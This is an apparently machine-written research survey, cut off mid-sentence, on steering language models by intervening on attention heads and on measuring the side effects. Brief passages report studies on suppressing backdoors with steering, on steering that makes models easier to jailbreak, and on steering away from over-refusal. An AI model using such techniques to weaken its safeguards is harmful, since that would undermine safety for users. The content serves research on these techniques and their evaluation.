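# Intervening on Few or Many Attention Heads in Language Models: Accuracy, Internal Effects and Side Effects

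## Attention heads and the ways of intervening on them

Attention-head intervention changes how a language model behaves without retraining it. A language model is a neural network that continues text, and attention heads are the many small, similar units inside it that gather information from earlier in the text. By altering what some heads contribute while the model runs, researchers have made models answer more truthfully, take on a persona, follow an instruction or reason more briefly. These changes can also make the text worse. Researchers disagree over how many heads to alter, and some doubt that the number matters much.

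### From text to the next token

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that a language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An intervention that stays on throughout an answer therefore acts once per token, and every token it changes becomes part of the input for the tokens after it.

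Most current models are transformers, and research on intervention usually describes them in terms from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token starts as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each with an attention block, made up of heads, and a feed-forward block, made up of neurons. Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the total into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

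For example, Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in total, and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). The largest model in the same family has 16,128 heads. Alpaca-7B, the older model that Wang and Veitch (2025) studied in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, also has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

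Later layers take their input only from the residual stream, and what a head adds to the stream stays there unless a later component cancels it. So changing one head in layer 14 can affect every layer above it.

### What one head computes

Heads are the only components that move information from one token to another; the feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately. In "Mary is a doctor. Her job is", a head at the last token might gather information from "doctor" and add it to the stream at "is", where the model uses it to predict the next word.

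For each token, the head multiplies the residual vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. In the example model each has 128 numbers. The head compares the query of the current token *i* with the key of every token *j* up to and including it, and the softmax turns these comparisons into attention weights:

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{128}}\right)$$

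The weights sum to one, and the head uses them to average the values, $r_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. An output matrix $W_O$ then expands the 128 numbers in $r_i$ back to 4,096, and the model adds the result to the stream. Queries and keys determine where the information comes from, while values and the output matrix determine what the head passes on. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two halves are separable, and some interventions change only one of them.

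Engineers usually write the last step differently. They stack the results of all 32 heads into one long vector and multiply it by one large matrix, which is faster to compute. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into 32 blocks, one per head, and the product falls apart into a sum. For one token in one layer, with $x$ the residual stream before the attention block and $x'$ the stream after it:

$$x' = x + \sum_{h=1}^{32} W_O^h \, r^h$$

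Each head has its own term, so one can change a single head without changing the other 31 terms in that layer. Heads in later layers compute their queries, keys and values from the altered stream, so their outputs can change too. Later components sometimes compensate for an altered one, an effect known as self-repair (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

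Real models add two complications. They rescale the stream before each block, so the effect of an added vector depends on how large the stream is at that point. Many of them also use grouped-query attention, which Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, call the predominant standard of recent years. Llama 3 8B has 32 heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four heads share each set. Every head still has its own attention weights and output, and the sum above still holds, but altering a stored key or value changes the input of four heads.

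### Four kinds of intervention

**Adding a vector** is what "steering" usually means. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) breaks it into three steps: choose a concept, compute a vector that captures it, and add the vector to the model's activations during generation. The most common vector is a difference of averages. For truthfulness, one runs the model over true and false answers, averages a head's activations on each set, and subtracts one average from the other. At a head, one adds the vector just before the output matrix, changing $r^h$ to $r^h + \alpha\theta^h$, where $\theta^h$ is the steering direction and $\alpha$ is the strength. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered for truthfulness this way in *Inference-Time Intervention*.

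An intervention can also remove part of a head's activation instead of adding to it. *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents CREST, a method that reduces backtracking and re-checking in models that reason at length. CREST acts only at the end of each reasoning step. It removes the part of a head's activation along the direction typical of backtracking and re-checking, then rescales the rest to the activation's original length.

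**Ablating a head.** Ablation removes a head's contribution and is used mainly for diagnosis. If the model loses an ability when a head is removed, the head presumably had a part in it. Ferrando and colleagues list several substitutes for the missing output, including a vector of zeros, the head's average output over a set of other texts, and its output on one other text. Zeros are the crudest choice because they can put the model in a state unlike any that ordinary text produces. Performance may then drop because the state is unusual, not because the model lost what the head supplied. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, scaled head outputs nearly to zero, by a factor such as 0.001, and then did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads. This random-head control is important to the dispute over whether selected heads are special.

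**Reweighting attention.** This kind of intervention changes the attention weights and leaves the values and the output matrix as they are. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) presents PASTA, a method in which a user marks part of the prompt, such as an instruction. In a chosen set of heads, PASTA multiplies the weight on every unmarked token by 0.01, then rescales all the weights so that they again sum to one. If a head puts 10% of its attention on the instruction and 90% elsewhere, the 90% shrinks to 0.9%, and after rescaling the instruction has about 92%.

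Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, show that this is the same as adding a constant, the logarithm of 0.01, to the scores of the unmarked tokens before the softmax. Two methods that act on every head also work by adding to the scores. SpotLight raises the instruction's scores wherever the instruction's share of attention falls below a target. InstaBoost, the method proposed in the same paper, adds one fixed number $B$ to the instruction's scores in all heads and layers, which multiplies its weight before rescaling by $e^B$. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) intervenes a step earlier, changing the keys of the marked tokens so that the ordinary computation produces higher scores. This makes it compatible with fast attention software that never builds the full table of weights.

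**Editing the weights.** The change can also go into the model's parameters, after which the model runs normally. Steer2Edit, from Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, adds a small correction $\lambda u k^\top$ to the output matrix of a single head, or to the corresponding weights of a single neuron. Mathematicians call such a correction rank-1, because it can push the output along one direction only. The head's contribution shifts by

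$$\lambda \,(k \cdot r^h)\, u$$

which always points along $u$ but varies in size with the head's current activation $r^h$. An added vector pushes equally hard on every token, whereas this edit pushes hard on some inputs and hardly at all on others. Sun and colleagues take $u$ from an ordinary steering direction and choose $k$ so that the edit is largest on the inputs where the head's own output along that direction already varies most. Components whose average output barely lines up with the direction receive no edit. Wang and Veitch used edits of a closely related form, but found them by training, and confined them to whichever heads they wanted to test.

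### Why a constant shift is a bias edit

The line between steering a model and editing it is thinner than these descriptions suggest. Take a layer in which some heads receive an added vector, and set $\theta^h$ to zero for the heads left alone. Then

$$x' = x + \sum_h W_O^h (r^h + \alpha\theta^h) = x + \sum_h W_O^h r^h + \alpha \sum_h W_O^h \theta^h$$

The last term contains neither $x$ nor $r^h$, so it is the same list of 4,096 numbers for every token of every text. A constant that a layer adds whatever its input is called a bias, and many neural networks already include such terms among their parameters. One can therefore compute the term once and store it as the bias of the layer's output matrix, with no need to intervene at run time. Li and colleagues did this and released an edited Llama 2 model. Llama-3.1-8B has no such bias to overwrite, since the settings listed in *Text-Trained LLMs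 Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) have attention bias switched off, so one has to add a new parameter of 4,096 numbers to each steered layer.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, extend the point to fine-tuning. Wherever a model computes $Wh + b$ from an activation $h$, they write the altered version as

$$(W + m_1 \Delta W)\,h + (b + m_2 \Delta b)$$

Steering changes only $b$. Standard LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, changes only $W$, and ordinary fine-tuning of selected weights can change both. Ablation also fits this scheme, since zeroing a head is equivalent to setting its block of the output matrix to zero, and replacing a head's output with its average is equivalent to zeroing the block and adding a bias.

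A shift is exactly equivalent to a bias only if it is the same at every token, including those in the prompt. CREST is not equivalent to a bias, because it acts only at some tokens and removes an amount that depends on the activation. Neither is PASTA, because its effect depends on which tokens the user has marked.

When constant shifts are applied to any number of heads in a layer, their combined effect is to add one vector to the residual stream. Shifting thirty heads slightly may therefore have much the same effect as shifting one head by a large amount. This is not always possible, because a single head's output matrix maps 128 numbers to 4,096, so the vectors it can add lie in a subspace of at most 128 dimensions. For three heads, the limit is 384. Using more heads in a layer thus widens the choice of directions, while using heads in more layers applies shifts at more points in the computation.

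### Breadth, strength and scale

Breadth is the number or share of attention heads that an intervention changes. In a model with 1,024 heads, 3 heads are 0.3%, 48 are 4.7% and 389 are 38%. Izawa and colleagues steered three heads of Llama-3.1-8B, all in one layer, and Li and colleagues settled on 48 heads of LLaMA-7B. The 38% comes from CREST's results on two smaller reasoning models, and 389 is that share of the 1,024 heads in the example. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes reweighting about a quarter of the heads in each steered layer, which is a quarter of all the model's heads only if the method steers every layer.

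Strength is how far the intervention moves each changed activation, and papers usually write it as α. Its unit differs between papers, so the same value of α can't be compared directly across them. For Li and colleagues, α counts standard deviations of a head's normal variation along the steering direction. For Xu and colleagues, the corresponding number, $m$, multiplies a vector that has its own length. In PASTA, α is the factor that shrinks attention to unmarked tokens, so a smaller α means a stronger intervention. CREST in its final form has no strength setting. The effects of breadth and strength are also not independent, because changing many heads usually produces a larger total push than changing few at the same α.

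A head is a larger target than a neuron and a smaller one than the residual stream. The example model has 14,336 neurons in each layer, or 458,752 in total, and each neuron can only add more or less of one fixed vector to the stream. A head can add any vector within its 128-dimensional slice. A change to the residual stream can go in any of the 4,096 directions, and it alters the combined output of every component so far. Izawa and colleagues suspect that this mixing is why steering the residual stream damages text, since a vector taken from the stream also carries information unrelated to the intended trait, and steering amplifies that too. Intervening on heads still changes the stream, because their outputs are added to it.

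There are three views on how many heads to change. Izawa and colleagues hold that steering a few well-chosen heads produces the desired behaviour with less damage to the text. Zhang and colleagues, who developed CREST, found that steering a large share of the heads gave the best balance of accuracy and brevity. Experiments by Wang and Veitch and by Xu and colleagues support a third view, that the number of heads matters less than the direction and strength of the intervention.

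## How side effects are measured

Researchers use several measures of damage to test whether steering a few heads harms a model less than steering many. The same steered model may look unharmed on one measure and badly damaged on another.

### Efficacy and specificity

An intervention should change its target and nothing else. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call the first requirement efficacy and the second specificity. Their test case is over-refusal, some models' tendency to refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, such as asking how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Efficacy in this test means that the model answers more of these requests.

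They divide specificity into three parts. General specificity concerns fluency and unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic. Control specificity concerns behaviour close to the target, such as whether the model still refuses to explain how to make a bomb. Robust specificity concerns that same behaviour under harder conditions, such as when the request comes with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. For each part, they measure the model before and after the intervention and report the difference.

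Goyal and Daumé list twelve earlier methods and benchmarks. Eight included a check of either fluency or benchmark accuracy, but none included both. Two included a check of a neighbouring behaviour, and none included a check under harder conditions. Goyal and Daumé found no measurement of side effects for three of the twelve.

A single score can also mislead when read without the others. When Goyal and Daumé steered Qwen-7B-Instruct with a vector found by training, its safety score on harmful requests rose from 0.88 to 0.93. But its accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.33 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing gives 0.25, and from 0.19 to 0.02 on school mathematics problems. The most likely explanation is that the model had mostly stopped working, and a model in that state rarely writes usable instructions of any kind, including harmful ones.

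### Changes in the model's predictions

The most sensitive measures compare probabilities. One runs the original and the altered model over the same ordinary text, such as a sample of web pages, and compares their next-token probabilities at every position. The usual comparison is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence of the new probabilities from the old:

$$D(p_{\text{new}} \,\|\, p_{\text{old}}) = \sum_i p_{\text{new}}(i)\, \ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}(i)}{p_{\text{old}}(i)}$$

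Suppose only three tokens could come next. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the altered model gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Then

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.7} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.2} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1} \approx -0.168 + 0.277 + 0 \approx 0.11$$

Divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when the predictions are identical. The order of comparison matters a little. The divergence of the old probabilities from the new is about 0.10 nats.

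KL divergence measures every change in the predictions, wanted or unwanted, but not whether the change is important. Moving 0.2 of probability from "large" to "big" can produce the same number as moving it from "safe" to "unsafe". Averaging over a text also hides whether the change is spread across many predictions or concentrated in a few. An altered model could leave 99 out of 100 predictions untouched and, in the other one, assign a probability of 1 to a token that had a probability of 1 in 60,000 in the original model. Its average divergence would be about 0.11 nats.

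Cross-entropy on ordinary text is simpler because it uses only the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is the average negative logarithm of that probability over the text. In the example, the cross-entropy at that position rises from 0.36 to 0.69 nats if the first token follows, and falls from 1.61 to 0.92 if the second does. Gains and losses can cancel, so cross-entropy may hardly move even though the predictions have changed a good deal. On the other hand, a rise in cross-entropy means the model has become worse at predicting real text, which KL divergence alone can't establish.

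Both measures use text that the altered model did not generate, so its own mistakes never become part of its input. When the model generates an answer, small disturbances can build up over a few hundred tokens.

### Perplexity

Perplexity is $e^H$, where $H$ is the cross-entropy in nats. A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

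In steering research, the steered model often writes an answer, and the original model, with steering off, then assigns a probability to each token. Izawa and colleagues compute perplexity from these probabilities. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) reports cross-entropy instead, because it is easier to interpret as steering gets stronger. This method tests the steered model's own writing and detects text that the original model would have been unlikely to produce.

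Perplexity can rise because an intervention worked as well as because it damaged the text. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) notes that perplexity measures how likely a text is under one particular distribution, not its meaning or usefulness. If the aim is to make a polite model rude, a fluent rude answer will be unlikely under the original model, so successful intervention will raise the perplexity.

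The original model's prompt matters for the same reason. Herbster and colleagues steered models towards honesty or compassion while a malicious system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) pushed them the other way. They then measured the cross-entropy of the answers under the unsteered model with a benign system prompt. A low cross-entropy here means the answer resembles what the well-behaved model would write, and they use this as evidence that steering restored the desired behaviour.

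Bad text can also be likely. If the original model gives each word of a passage a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. If the text then falls into a loop and the original model gives each repeated word a probability of 0.8, the perplexity over the loop is only 1.25. A model stuck on one word can therefore score better than a model writing normally.

A single outlier can also skew average perplexity. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, steering raised average perplexity on ELI5, a set of questions that call for simple explanations, but most of the rise came from a spike in one model.

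### Repetition

Perplexity can miss loops, so it makes sense to count repetition directly. Herbster and colleagues use two measures for conversations. The first, which catches paraphrase, is the share of sentences in an answer that closely resemble a sentence from an earlier turn. A separate model turns the sentences into vectors, and a pair counts as close if its cosine similarity is above 0.8. The second, which catches stock phrases, is the share of distinct four-token sequences in the current turn that had already appeared in an earlier one.

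Both numbers rise as any conversation gets longer, because there is more earlier text to match, so they are hard to interpret without comparing them to those from an unsteered conversation of the same length.

One honesty experiment compared three methods of steering Llama-3.3-70B. In each of 20 scenarios, a steered copy of the model answered questions from an unsteered copy over five turns. One method adds the same vector to every token, and the other two change only the tokens whose activations fall on the dishonest side of a boundary. A judge model rated the text about equally coherent under all three. The fixed vector produced the most repetition, while the better of the two selective methods stayed close to the unsteered baseline. A judge that sees only one answer at a time may not penalize a good answer for closely resembling the previous one. Repetition counts, however, easily miss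 nonsense that keeps changing.

### Coherence scored by a judge model

The most direct way to check whether text still makes sense is to have a person read it. When there are thousands of answers to score, researchers usually use a second language model instead.

Izawa and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as a judge to score each answer from 0 to 100. A score of 0 means that the text isn't valid English, 50 that it rambles or seems confused, and 100 that the model being evaluated clearly understood the question and shows no hallucination or confusion. They instruct the judge to ignore correctness, so a completely wrong answer can still score 100. They average the judge's most likely scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the number it writes. They use the same judge with a separate prompt to score how strongly the answer shows the intended trait.

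They print some of the scored answers. In one series Qwen2.5-7B explains how to recycle household items, under a system prompt that asks for humour, with a steering vector for humour added at increasing strength:

| Strength α | Humour score | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | about 10 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 |

At a steering strength of 1.0, the answer is still a numbered list, but it is cluttered with pointless film references. At 2.5, it consists mostly of the word "like". The humour score at 1.5 is almost the same as with no steering, so measuring only efficacy would not have revealed a problem.

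To check the judge, Izawa and colleagues asked three people which answer in each pair was more coherent. The people agreed with the judge on 91.7% of the choices, and on 92.8% for the trait scores. But the pairs were easy, because in each coherence pair one answer had scored above 80 and the other between 10 and 30. The test shows that the judge can tell sound text from broken text, but it doesn't show whether a difference between 85 and 78 is meaningful.

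Style may also affect the coherence score. Answers with low scores often had whole words in capitals and few line breaks, especially for the passionate, humorous and sycophantic personas. Izawa and colleagues suspect that steering had made the writing more emotionally intense. If so, the judge may sometimes have given lower scores to a style that steering was supposed to produce. The humorous recycling answer scored only 78.3 even before steering.

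"Coherence" also means different things in different papers. Herbster and colleagues ask their judge about fluency, structure and grammar, so a fluent answer to the wrong question could score well. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, score fluency from 0 to 2 and separately score whether the answer addresses the instruction. Separate scores make it possible to tell whether a model has stopped writing grammatically or stopped addressing the instruction.

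### Tests with fixed answers

Benchmarks don't need judges because a program can check the answers. The two most common in this field are MMLU and IFEval. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on a wide range of academic subjects. IFEval consists of prompts with instructions that software can verify, such as a minimum number of words or a keyword to include. Under its strict scoring, an answer counts only if it follows every instruction in the prompt.

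Izawa and colleagues compared both tests, and perplexity, with judged coherence. They added persona vectors to the residual stream at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B and of Llama-3.1-8B, pushing each model towards and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (chronic defeatism). At high strengths, coherence fell in both directions, but it fell sooner and more steeply towards the trait.

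MMLU accuracy stayed within 0.5% of its original value for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the text had already become incoherent. IFEval scores declined modestly, but the decline became clear only at stronger settings than those at which coherence collapsed. Perplexity is of some use as a warning, but it is unreliable. In Qwen, it worsened by about the same amount whether the push was towards the trait or away from it, so it did not reflect the difference between the two directions. In Llama, it rose markedly when the push was towards the trait, roughly in line with the fall in coherence.

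The form of the tests probably explains much of the gap. When a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, the model scores a point if the right letter is still the most probable one, however much the other probabilities have shifted. The model also writes too little for errors to accumulate. IFEval requires longer answers, but a program that only counts words or looks for a keyword can pass an incoherent answer.

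*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) similarly reports that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. The researchers used steering to try to suppress backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger in the prompt sets off, in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They found no single steering intervention that switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking the model. This result would be easy to miss with a test on which broken models still do well.

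This weakens an argument that researchers sometimes base on flat benchmark scores. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering made models easier to jailbreak, while accuracy on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, typically changed by less than 5%. The paper cites these small changes as evidence that steering itself caused the safety problem, rather than a general decline in performance. This may well be right, but the two tests only rule out a decline in knowledge. Checking the models' written answers would make the case stronger.

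Judged coherence can't replace the benchmarks, however, because a model can become less capable while its text still reads well. Herbster and colleagues chose the layer and strength for each method so that coherence stayed at 90% or more of its normal level. At these settings, the fixed vector still lowered scores on MMLU and on two tests of general helpfulness, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench.

When an intervention acts only on some tokens, its effect on benchmark scores also depends on whether it acts on the benchmark's prompts. With one of Herbster and colleagues' selective methods, Qwen kept its benchmark scores when steered towards honesty, but Llama's scores fell somewhat. In Llama, ordinary prompts from AlpacaEval and MMLU produced activations near the boundary between honest and dishonest activations, or on the dishonest side, so the method altered them too. If those activations had been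 clearly on the honest side, the method would have left them unchanged and the benchmarks would have shown no damage, even if the method had harmed the model's behaviour on the tokens it was meant to change.

### Comparing methods by their trade-off curves

All these measures depend on how strong the intervention is. Yang and colleagues tested 23 ways of controlling two Gemma models and found that efficacy and side effects generally rise together as the intervention gets stronger, so a method may have few side effects only because its intervention is weak.

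Using the same α for every method doesn't solve this, since α has no common unit. Izawa and colleagues tried α from 0.5 to 10 when steering the residual stream, but went up to 14 when steering a few heads because the trait grew more slowly with α.

Another option is to combine effect and quality into one score and compare methods, each at the strength where it scores highest. Yang and colleagues do this for some of their tests, using a formula from an earlier benchmark, AxBench. The formula takes the harmonic mean of three scores from 0 to 2, for presence of the target concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. An answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, but one that scores 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, so a strong effect can't make up for incoherent text. Testing each method only at its best setting doesn't show how it behaves when the user wants a milder effect or can accept less damage. Yang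 and colleagues also note that they picked the setting on the same examples they scored, which makes the results somewhat optimistic.

To draw a trade-off curve, researchers run each method at many strengths and plot the target effect against coherence, with one point per strength. At the same coherence, the method with the larger effect is better. When the curves cross, as they often do, a summary number is useful.

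Izawa and colleagues define one as follows. First choose a floor $\tau$, the lowest coherence that is still acceptable. They use 80. Then take each method's highest coherence score, and let the lowest of these be the ceiling $c_{\max}$, so that the comparison stays within a range that every method can reach. For each coherence level $c$ between the two, let $t(c)$ be the largest effect that the method achieves with a coherence of at least $c$. The score is the average of $t(c)$:

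$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{c_{\max}-\tau}\int_{\tau}^{c_{\max}} t(c)\,dc$$

Suppose a method, run at three strengths, gives an effect of 60 with coherence 82, an effect of 40 with coherence 90, and an effect of 20 with coherence 95. The floor is 80 and the ceiling 95. Anyone who requires a coherence between 80 and 82 can have an effect of 60. Between 82 and 90 the best available effect is 40, and between 90 and 95 it is 20. The score is

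$$\frac{2\times 60 + 8\times 40 + 5\times 20}{15} = \frac{540}{15} = 36$$

Consider a second method with an effect of 50 at coherence 81, 45 at coherence 92, and 15 at coherence 95. At the strongest settings, the first method has both more effect and more coherence, while at the middle settings the second does. Either comparison would look decisive if published alone. Over the whole range, the second method scores about 39, higher than the first.

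The ranking also depends on the floor. If the floor drops from 80 to 70, the first method scores 45.6 and the second 43.6, which reverses their order. Such a score is only as sound as the reason for choosing its floor, and when the difference is small, it is worth checking whether another floor changes the ranking.

If the floor and ceiling stay fixed, trying more strengths can raise a method's score but never lower it, because $t(c)$ is the best result available. Each method therefore needs a range of strengths wide enough to include its peak. Izawa and colleagues extended the range wherever the trait was still rising at its end. Steering a few heads scored higher than steering the residual stream in most of their comparisons.

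Yang and colleagues draw similar curves but replace coherence with a combined measure of many side effects. This broader measure also covers knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks, but it can show a small overall loss even when one ability gets much worse. They also include ordinary prompting as a baseline, in which a language model writes a short instruction for the target concept and a program puts it in front of the user's request. Every activation steering method they tested that had a stronger effect than this baseline also had more side effects. One of these methods, which learns a direction and varies its strength from token to token, raised the larger model's concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the other measures.

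Some tests were also in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The steering effect often carried over, but fluency and relevance tended to drop more than in English. A trade-off curve measured on one kind of prompt may therefore be too favourable for another.

### Random directions and random heads

Any large push on a model's activations will change what it writes, and some of that change may look like success. For example, a model that has stopped working will also stop showing an unwanted behaviour. To rule out effects that come from the disturbance itself, researchers apply a push of the same size in a random direction.

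Harabor and colleagues built one steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had earlier used to detect models with backdoors, and it worked no better than random directions. Without this comparison, readers might have taken any backdoors it suppressed as evidence that the direction was meaningful. A direction built from the trigger did better, but in practice a user wouldn't know the trigger.

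The simplest way to make a random direction is to draw random numbers. Yang and colleagues instead take the texts from which they would compute a real steering vector, shuffle them into two arbitrary groups, and subtract one group's average activation from the other's. This is a stricter test in one respect, because a shuffled vector tends to follow the directions along which the model's activations vary most, while a vector of random numbers points mostly in directions along which they hardly vary. But the averages of two arbitrary groups lie close together, so the shuffled vector is usually much shorter than the real one. Unless researchers rescale it to the same length, it will look harmless because it changes the activations very little.

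Random directions test only the choice of direction, so testing the choice of heads requires a random-head control like the one Ma and colleagues used for ablation. For steering, each random head gets a direction computed in the same way as for the selected heads, so that only the selection differs. If the random heads do as well as the selected ones, selecting heads gave no benefit.

If the selected heads all sit in one layer and the random ones come from anywhere in the model, a difference between them may be due to the layer. Drawing the random heads from the same layer avoids this problem. A layer with 32 heads contains 4,960 possible sets of three, so one can draw a hundred of them and see where the selected set ranks.

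Steering randomly chosen heads may appear to cause few side effects only because it has little effect of any kind. These heads need their own trade-off curve, measured at steering strengths high enough to produce the target effect if they can produce it.

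## The case for intervening on a few selected heads

Researchers who steer only a few heads argue that many behaviours depend mainly on a small number of heads, and that those heads carry less unrelated information than the residual stream. Izawa and colleagues cite earlier findings that the residual stream mixes factual knowledge, truthfulness, and representations of space and time, so a vector taken from it affects more than the intended trait.

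Tallini, Basile and colleagues (2026), in *LocUS*, trace a similar problem to the data. A difference of averages includes every way the two sets of texts differ. If the rude examples happen to be shorter and mostly about sport, the vector pushes the model towards short texts about sport as well as rudeness. Steering only the heads that produce rudeness leaves out what the other heads contributed to the difference. The selected heads still carry some unrelated differences, so Tallini and colleagues also restrict the directions in which they steer each head.

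If this is right, the best place to intervene is where the behaviour first enters the residual stream. Supporting this claim requires a way to find that place and evidence that intervening there achieves the same effect with less damage.

### Ranking heads with probes

Inference-Time Intervention (Li and colleagues, 2023) is an early version of the idea that researchers still use as a baseline. It uses probes to select heads. Probes are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to test what information the activations carry. The training data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Pairing each question with several true and false answers gave 5,918 labelled examples.

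Li and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B over each question and answer and recorded the activation of every head at the last token. They then trained one probe per head, which estimates the probability that the answer is true from a weighted sum of the head's 128 numbers:

$$p(\text{true}) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta^h \cdot r^h)$$

They trained the probes on four fifths of the examples and tested them on the rest. For many heads, the probe did no better than guessing, which gives 50% accuracy. The probe for the best head, in layer 14, reached 83.3%.

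The method ranks all heads by probe accuracy, keeps the top $K$, and shifts each of them at every generated token:

$$r^h \;\rightarrow\; r^h + \alpha\,\sigma^h\,\theta^h$$

Here $\sigma^h$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along $\theta^h$, so a head that normally varies a lot gets a larger shift. The direction $\theta^h$ can be either the probe's weights or the difference between the head's average activations on true and false answers. The difference of averages worked better, and Li and colleagues used it in their main experiments.

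A model that answers every question with "I have no comment" never says anything false, so the main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. This score rose and then fell as the intervention got stronger, because a weak intervention changes little and a strong one makes the model decline to comment more often. Li and colleagues had no theoretical reason to prefer any setting, so they tried a range of values on 81 questions, weighed several scores, and chose $K = 48$ and $\alpha = 15$.

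Steering with directions learned from 5% of the TruthfulQA questions raised LLaMA-7B's score from 30.5% to 43.5%. With directions learned from half of the questions, steering doubled the score of Alpaca, a version of the model trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. The same settings also raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on MMLU from 35.7% to 40.2%, perhaps because MMLU's questions resemble those in TruthfulQA.

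The method substantially changed the models' predictions on ordinary web text, with a KL divergence from the original predictions of 0.40 nats for LLaMA-7B and 0.61 for Alpaca, although Li and colleagues describe it as minimally invasive. Plain prompting also did better than steering alone. The unsteered LLaMA-7B scored 49.5% with some example questions and answers in the prompt, and adding steering raised that by only about two points.

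### Selected heads against all heads

Li and colleagues also asked why one shouldn't intervene on every head. They compared their method with two alternatives, each at its best strength. One steered all heads, and the other steered as many individual numbers as the selected heads contain, chosen one by one from anywhere in the model.

| What is steered in LLaMA-7B | Best α | Truthful and informative | Truthful | KL divergence |
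|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 30.5% | 31.6% | 0 |
| All heads | 5 | 35.4% | 37.1% | 0.08 |
| Individually chosen numbers | 15 | 39.2% | 55.3% | 1.95 |
| Selected heads | 20 | 42.3% | 45.1% | 0.27 |

Selecting heads gave the highest score, and Li and colleagues conclude that it is important to keep interventions sparse. But steering all heads was less disruptive, with less than a third of the KL divergence. Its score stopped improving at a lower level as the steering got stronger. Comparing the two methods only at their best settings doesn't show which would be less disruptive at the same truthfulness.

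The intervention strengths are also hard to compare. For the all-head version, Li and colleagues joined the outputs of all 1,024 heads into one vector of 131,072 numbers and trained a single probe on it. If they scaled the probe's direction to length one, as they did for single heads, a typical head's share of it has a length of about 1/32. An α of 5 along this joint direction may then shift each head's output much less than an α of 5 along that head's own direction.

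The type of direction may matter even more. The 42.3% score came from steering along differences of averages, whereas the all-head version appears to have used the weights of the joint probe. When Li and colleagues steered the selected heads along probe weights, the score was only 34.8%, with a divergence of 0.06, almost exactly the all-head result. The type of direction, rather than the number of heads, could therefore explain the whole gap.

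Better evidence for treating heads as units comes from the version that changed individually chosen numbers. Changing these numbers, which were scattered across many heads, made the model the most truthful but did more harm than changing the same quantity of numbers in whole heads. Only about 71% of the model's answers were informative, against 94% with selected heads, and its divergence was seven times as high.

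### Tracing a persona to three heads

A probe finds heads whose activations contain information about a behaviour, but those heads may do little to produce it. Izawa and colleagues instead looked for where a persona enters the residual stream. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B the same questions with system prompts that either asked for a trait, such as humour, or discouraged it. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations under the two kinds of prompt. They computed it at the input and output of every attention and feed-forward block, and compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

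In Qwen, the persona vector in the residual stream changed gradually over the early layers, turned sharply after the attention block of layer 20, and then kept nearly the same direction to the end of the model. In Llama, the turn came at layer 14. Ordinary text did not produce this pattern. When Izawa and colleagues steered the output of one block at a time, the trait grew substantially stronger only when they steered the attention blocks at these turns. The exception was hallucination in Qwen, for which the effective block was in layer 19. Steering the feed-forward blocks had very little effect.

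To find the heads within the block, let $v^h$ be the persona vector of head $h$, measured before the output matrix. The head adds $W_O^h v^h$ to the persona vector of the whole attention block, which is therefore

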